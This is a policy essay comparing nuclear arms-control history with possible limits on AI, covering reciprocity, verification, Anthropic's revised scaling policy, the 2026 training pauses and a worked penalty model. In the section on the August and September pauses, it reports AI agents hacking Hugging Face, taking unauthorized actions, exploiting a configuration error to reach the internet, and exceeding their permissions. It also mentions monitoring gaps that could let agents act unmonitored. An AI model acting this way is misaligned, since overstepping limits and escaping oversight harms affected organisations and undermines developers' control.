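Fear explains well which states seriously wanted a first bomb. But limits on AI would be more like the test bans, because the leading countries already have the technology and would be agreeing not to develop it further. Fear explains less well why states broke or refused the test bans. The largest bomb Khrushchev tested in 1961 was too big to be a practical weapon, and the American Atomic Energy Commission opposed even a ban that would have exempted tests too small to detect.

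The claim that only verified reciprocity keeps states restrained is too strong. The United States kept its halt on nuclear testing while China and France tested, and Gorbachev's earlier pause lasted eighteen months while the United States went on testing.

Reciprocity still mattered in each case. The Soviet pause ended soon after an American test, and Congress acted only after Moscow had stopped testing again. Governments were willing to pause first, but they did not promise to keep pausing if the other side kept testing.

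Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, make a stronger case for reciprocity. They argue that a treaty's legal status has little effect on compliance, and that states hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Domestic institutions made democracies somewhat slower to respond to an enemy's violations with their own, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

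In the wars Morrow studied, armies had to decide whether to use a weapon against an enemy who could soon retaliate, whereas an agreement on AI would mostly limit what people develop in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that many threats and inducements keep states to agreements in peacetime, while fear of reprisal is what restrains armies in war. BlueDot Impact's collection of excerpts, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, lists peacetime tools against nuclear proliferation, including sanctions, export controls and alliances that make a bomb unnecessary.

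Those tools work best on states that depend on a stronger one, as Taiwan did. Nobody can offer to protect the United States or China, and sanctions against either would hurt the countries that imposed them. Since these two countries lead in AI, reciprocity probably matters more for AI than it did for stopping the spread of the bomb.

Reciprocity also requires an opponent who can retaliate. In another excerpt in the collection, Scharre points out that Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but not against enemies who could have responded with gas. A government with a large lead in AI might feel equally free to ignore an agreement.

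Verification is also difficult. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforcing the ban on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same from outside. There is no comparable measurement for what an AI system might do. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change its software after the inspectors had left. They see more hope in controlling the specialised chips that companies need in large numbers to train the most advanced models. However, running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and copies can spread.

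The fear of falling behind may also last longer with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear state gains little from more warheads once it is sure it could strike back after an attack. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the failed attempts in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) saw no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful.

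### What nuclear comparisons say about private developers

The nuclear record provides little evidence about companies that break agreements, because the agreements rarely bound arms makers. Governments signed the treaties and ordered the weapons. Much of the lobbying for weapons came from organizations without a profit motive, including the American weapons laboratories, which provide the best evidence for payment as a remedy. None of these cases tested whether fines would restrain an arms company.

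Writers who compare nuclear weapons with AI have therefore treated private ownership as a reason for caution. Zaidi and Dafoe list it among the main differences between the two technologies and expect companies to push the science forward whatever governments do. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that companies competing to be first may give too little weight to national interests.

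*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) is mainly about states that want AI for military use. Maas argued that shared norms can slow the spread of weapons and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs draws on that work in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programs were, and that heavy lobbying may distort the debate about safety. The nuclear scientists also had a stake, as the campaign against a test ban showed, but it was in continued work rather than sales.

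McNamara also sees conflicting interests within the government. Washington has less control over AI companies than over its own weapons program, and strict rules might slow the companies that give it a lead over rivals. So a government that ought to punish a company for breaking a limit may also want that company to succeed.

The strongest evidence that companies get around controls for profit comes from computer chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Lamberth and Scharre pointed out that the rules gave private firms a financial reason to redesign their manufacturing equipment without American technology so that they could keep selling to China. The Bulletin article accuses Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of repeatedly circumventing the controls. Selling a product designed to stay just inside the rules doesn't break them, but it is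 clear enough that the motive is profit rather than fear, since a chip maker has little to fear from the buyer.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, calls traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. RAND is more open to copying nuclear treaties, provided that AI turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to develop, and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor.

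### Anthropic drops a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gave a reason for weakening a promise, and the reason sounded much like the security explanation for an arms race. The promise was part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

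Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which everyone would be safer if all held back but nobody gains much by holding back alone. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

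Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Robert McNamara's worst-case planning for the missile force was similar. In both cases the planners' fear could be sincere, and they also had an interest in a larger program.

The new policy still promises restraint in some circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
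| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promise about competitors with strong safety measures is a form of verified reciprocity offered by a company. Anthropic acknowledges the usual difficulty, which is that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. It has revised the policy four times since February, and the July 2026 version still lists these commitments.

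The older promise was less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund found a footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. In 2024 the company broadened this exception to cover a competitor about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has an exit clause, but a state using it must give other governments notice, while Anthropic could change its own policy.

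A sceptic can point out that Anthropic sells access to its models and would lose customers, investors and staff in a long pause. Fear of competitors sounds more respectable than fear of losing sales, so the company would probably have given it as the reason whichever was true. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should have pressed harder for regulation. They also suggest modest commitments that it could have made alone, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. A company worried only about falling behind would have had little reason to leave out such commitments.

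Anthropic may also have had motives besides commerce and security. It said that American policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* describes the change as coming "amid threats" from the US Department of Defense. The timing does not show that the threats caused the change, but a company that depends on a government's goodwill may fear that government as well as its competitors.

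Some evidence also supports the charitable reading. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also called for outside bodies to judge the safety of all leading developers. In the policy, it asks regulators to spare smaller competitors unnecessary costs, which weakens the possible criticism that it was trying to burden them.

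Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more positive. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and they think it better for a company to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises it will not fulfill. They also describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would have obliged it to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. American nuclear weapons laboratories have a similar conflict of interest when they certify warheads.

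Anthropic's promise to delay when far ahead would best distinguish fear of rivals from desire for revenue. A company that feared only its rivals could wait while it had a large lead, whereas one that mainly wanted revenue would be tempted to sell. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead, so outsiders could not easily tell if it had broken the promise.

### The pauses of August and September

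The companies did pause some training in 2026, each after its own systems had misbehaved. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. The company had committed to a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

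Anthropic disclosed two weeks later that it had slowed parts of its own development after similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes the company explaining that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where its models train. Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

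Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for government help in building a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. A popular commentator who writes as Roon called the pauses a possible success for the letter, but wished that the companies had acted "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". The incidents explain the timing better than the letter does, though the letter may have made it easier for each company to admit that it was slowing down.

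In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and blocked internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

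Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved a planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stick to what it was allowed to do.

These decisions count against the claim that only fines or payments will make a company hold back. Nobody paid OpenAI or Anthropic to pause, and no regulator is reported to have ordered them to. But they do not show that either company would sacrifice much profit for safety. An agent that breaks into other people's computers is a commercial liability, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A profit-seeking company would also withdraw a faulty product. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that works well and that customers want when a competitor is about to release something similar.

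A charitable reading is that the companies accepted delays in a fierce race and disclosed embarrassing failures, while a sceptical one is that they chose how long to stop and when to declare the problem solved. Outsiders have only a partial view. In a review earlier in 2026, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since corrected every weakness that affected its main safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

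### A government that would not slow down

In September 2026 the executives were asking for restraint and the president was refusing it, which doesn't fit the simple contrast between companies that race for profit and a government that restrains them. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. This resembles a Cold War idea that Eoin McNamara suggests adapting to AI, in which one side makes a small concession and invites the other to reciprocate.

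On 29 September AP reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord under which the companies would set up internal controls and a board committee and appoint an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so it gives the government no power to fine a company that ignores it.

Trump's refusal is consistent with fear of China, with a wish for investment and growth before elections, and with pride in American leadership. As with the nuclear decisions, a speech cannot show which motive mattered most. If the government's main concern is Chinese AI, an agreement with Beijing could change its policy. An agreement would do less to change a policy driven by concern for the stock market or for the companies' political support.

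The executives' position is also open to doubt. They risk little by calling for a slowdown while the president refuses to impose one, and doing so gives them a defence if something goes wrong. But executives who wanted only to grow their companies could have welcomed his refusal and said nothing. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earlier suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also risk breaking competition law, so they have a practical reason to want the government involved.

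### An illustrative example

Some invented numbers help show how mixed motives change the size of the penalty an agreement needs. They are not estimates of any real country or company.

Suppose that breaking an agreement is worth 100 units to whoever breaks it. Part of the gain is protection against rivals who may be cheating already. Part is organisational or commercial, such as budgets, jobs and sales, and the rest is prestige. Verified reciprocity removes the gain that comes from fear, because everyone can see that the rivals are complying. A penalty then has to outweigh what is left. If R is the remaining gain and p is the chance of detection, the penalty P must satisfy

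p × P ≥ R, so P must be at least R ÷ p.

The table assumes a detection chance of 50 percent, or p = 0.5.

| Who might defect | Fear of rivals | Organisational or commercial gain | Prestige | Gain left after verified reciprocity | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State moved mainly by security | 70 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Company moved mainly by profit | 20 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 160 |
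| State with strong domestic interests | 40 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 120 |

Without reciprocity, each would need a penalty of 200. Reciprocity reduces this by 140 for the security-minded state and by only 40 for the company, so the simple contrast is right about the direction. But both still need a penalty, and a state with powerful weapons laboratories or arms makers needs one twice as large as the textbook state does.

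A company can also be easier to deter than a state. Suppose a company fears its competitors as much as Anthropic's policy implies, and its motives are 60 for fear, 30 for commercial gain and 10 for prestige. Verified reciprocity removes the fear and leaves 40, so the penalty has to be 80, which is less than the state with strong domestic interests requires.

Weak verification raises the penalty needed to deter the security-minded state more than it does for the profit-minded company. If inspections remove only half of each party's fear, the penalty needed for the state rises from 60 to 130, while the penalty for the company rises from 160 to 180. Money spent on better inspection therefore does much more to restrain the state than the company.

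Compensation affects a different column. If a government fully compensates its laboratories or a company for what they would lose, only prestige remains, and the penalties fall to 20 for the security-minded state and the company and 30 for the state with strong domestic interests. The American settlement with the weapons laboratories followed this reasoning, which assumes that nobody takes the money and cheats anyway.

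One of the example's two weak assumptions is that a party keeps its gain even if it is caught. If it loses the gain when caught, the penalties in the table halve, to 30, 80 and 60. Losing the gain is more realistic for a company than for a state, because a court could order a company to withdraw a model, but a state keeps what it learned from a nuclear test.

The more serious assumption is that reciprocity leaves the other gains unchanged. When every competitor holds back, a company that secretly goes ahead may have the only advanced product on the market. If that raised its commercial gain by half, from 70 to 105, the gain left after reciprocity would be 115 and the penalty would have to be 230, more than the 200 needed when everyone was racing. A state might face the same temptation if a secret lead offered it military dominance. Agreements would then most need strong enforcement when others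 were complying.

### Law, customers and money

Even if companies and states have similar mixtures of motives, a government can compel a company in ways that nobody can compel a great power. By law, it can demand records, send inspectors, fine the company, and prosecute its managers. Some such laws now exist for AI. Williams and Freund note that company policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

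Domestic law has limits that the worked example leaves out. A fine cannot take more than a company owns, so it may not deter a company that is gambling on a prize worth more than its present assets. An American statute can reassure Anthropic about OpenAI, but it cannot reassure either of them about a Chinese competitor. That would require an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, so a company's restraint can depend on the same verified reciprocity that was supposed to be a remedy for states. Domestic enforcement also worries people who distrust such an agreement, because American courts would hold American companies to it whether or not China complied.

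Paying for restraint is harder with AI companies than it was with the weapons laboratories. A laboratory had, in effect, one customer, the government, which could buy other work from the same people when it no longer wanted tests. AI companies earn their money from businesses and individuals, and the government cannot order them to pay for a model that the company has agreed not to build.

The amounts are also very different. In 1993 the budget office had to find at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons program. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That one company's revenue is about 18 times the 1993 figure, before adjusting for inflation, and about twice the administration's fiscal 2027 request for the whole National Nuclear Security Administration.

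Restraint would cost a company less than its full revenue, because a company that delayed its next model could keep selling its current one and would save the expense of training. If a delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue, it would lose about $6.5 billion a year. A government could afford that for one company, but it would have to pay several, and investors would expect compensation for future growth as well as present sales. The government could not easily check a company's claim for compensation, because the company would know far more about what its unfinished model was worth.

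The distinction between customers may become less clear. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies, meant to bring advanced models into military use. If the government becomes a major buyer, it will have more money to reward restraint, since it can offer an AI company other work, as it did the laboratories. But it will also have generals and officials who depend on the next model and may argue against any agreement that delays it.
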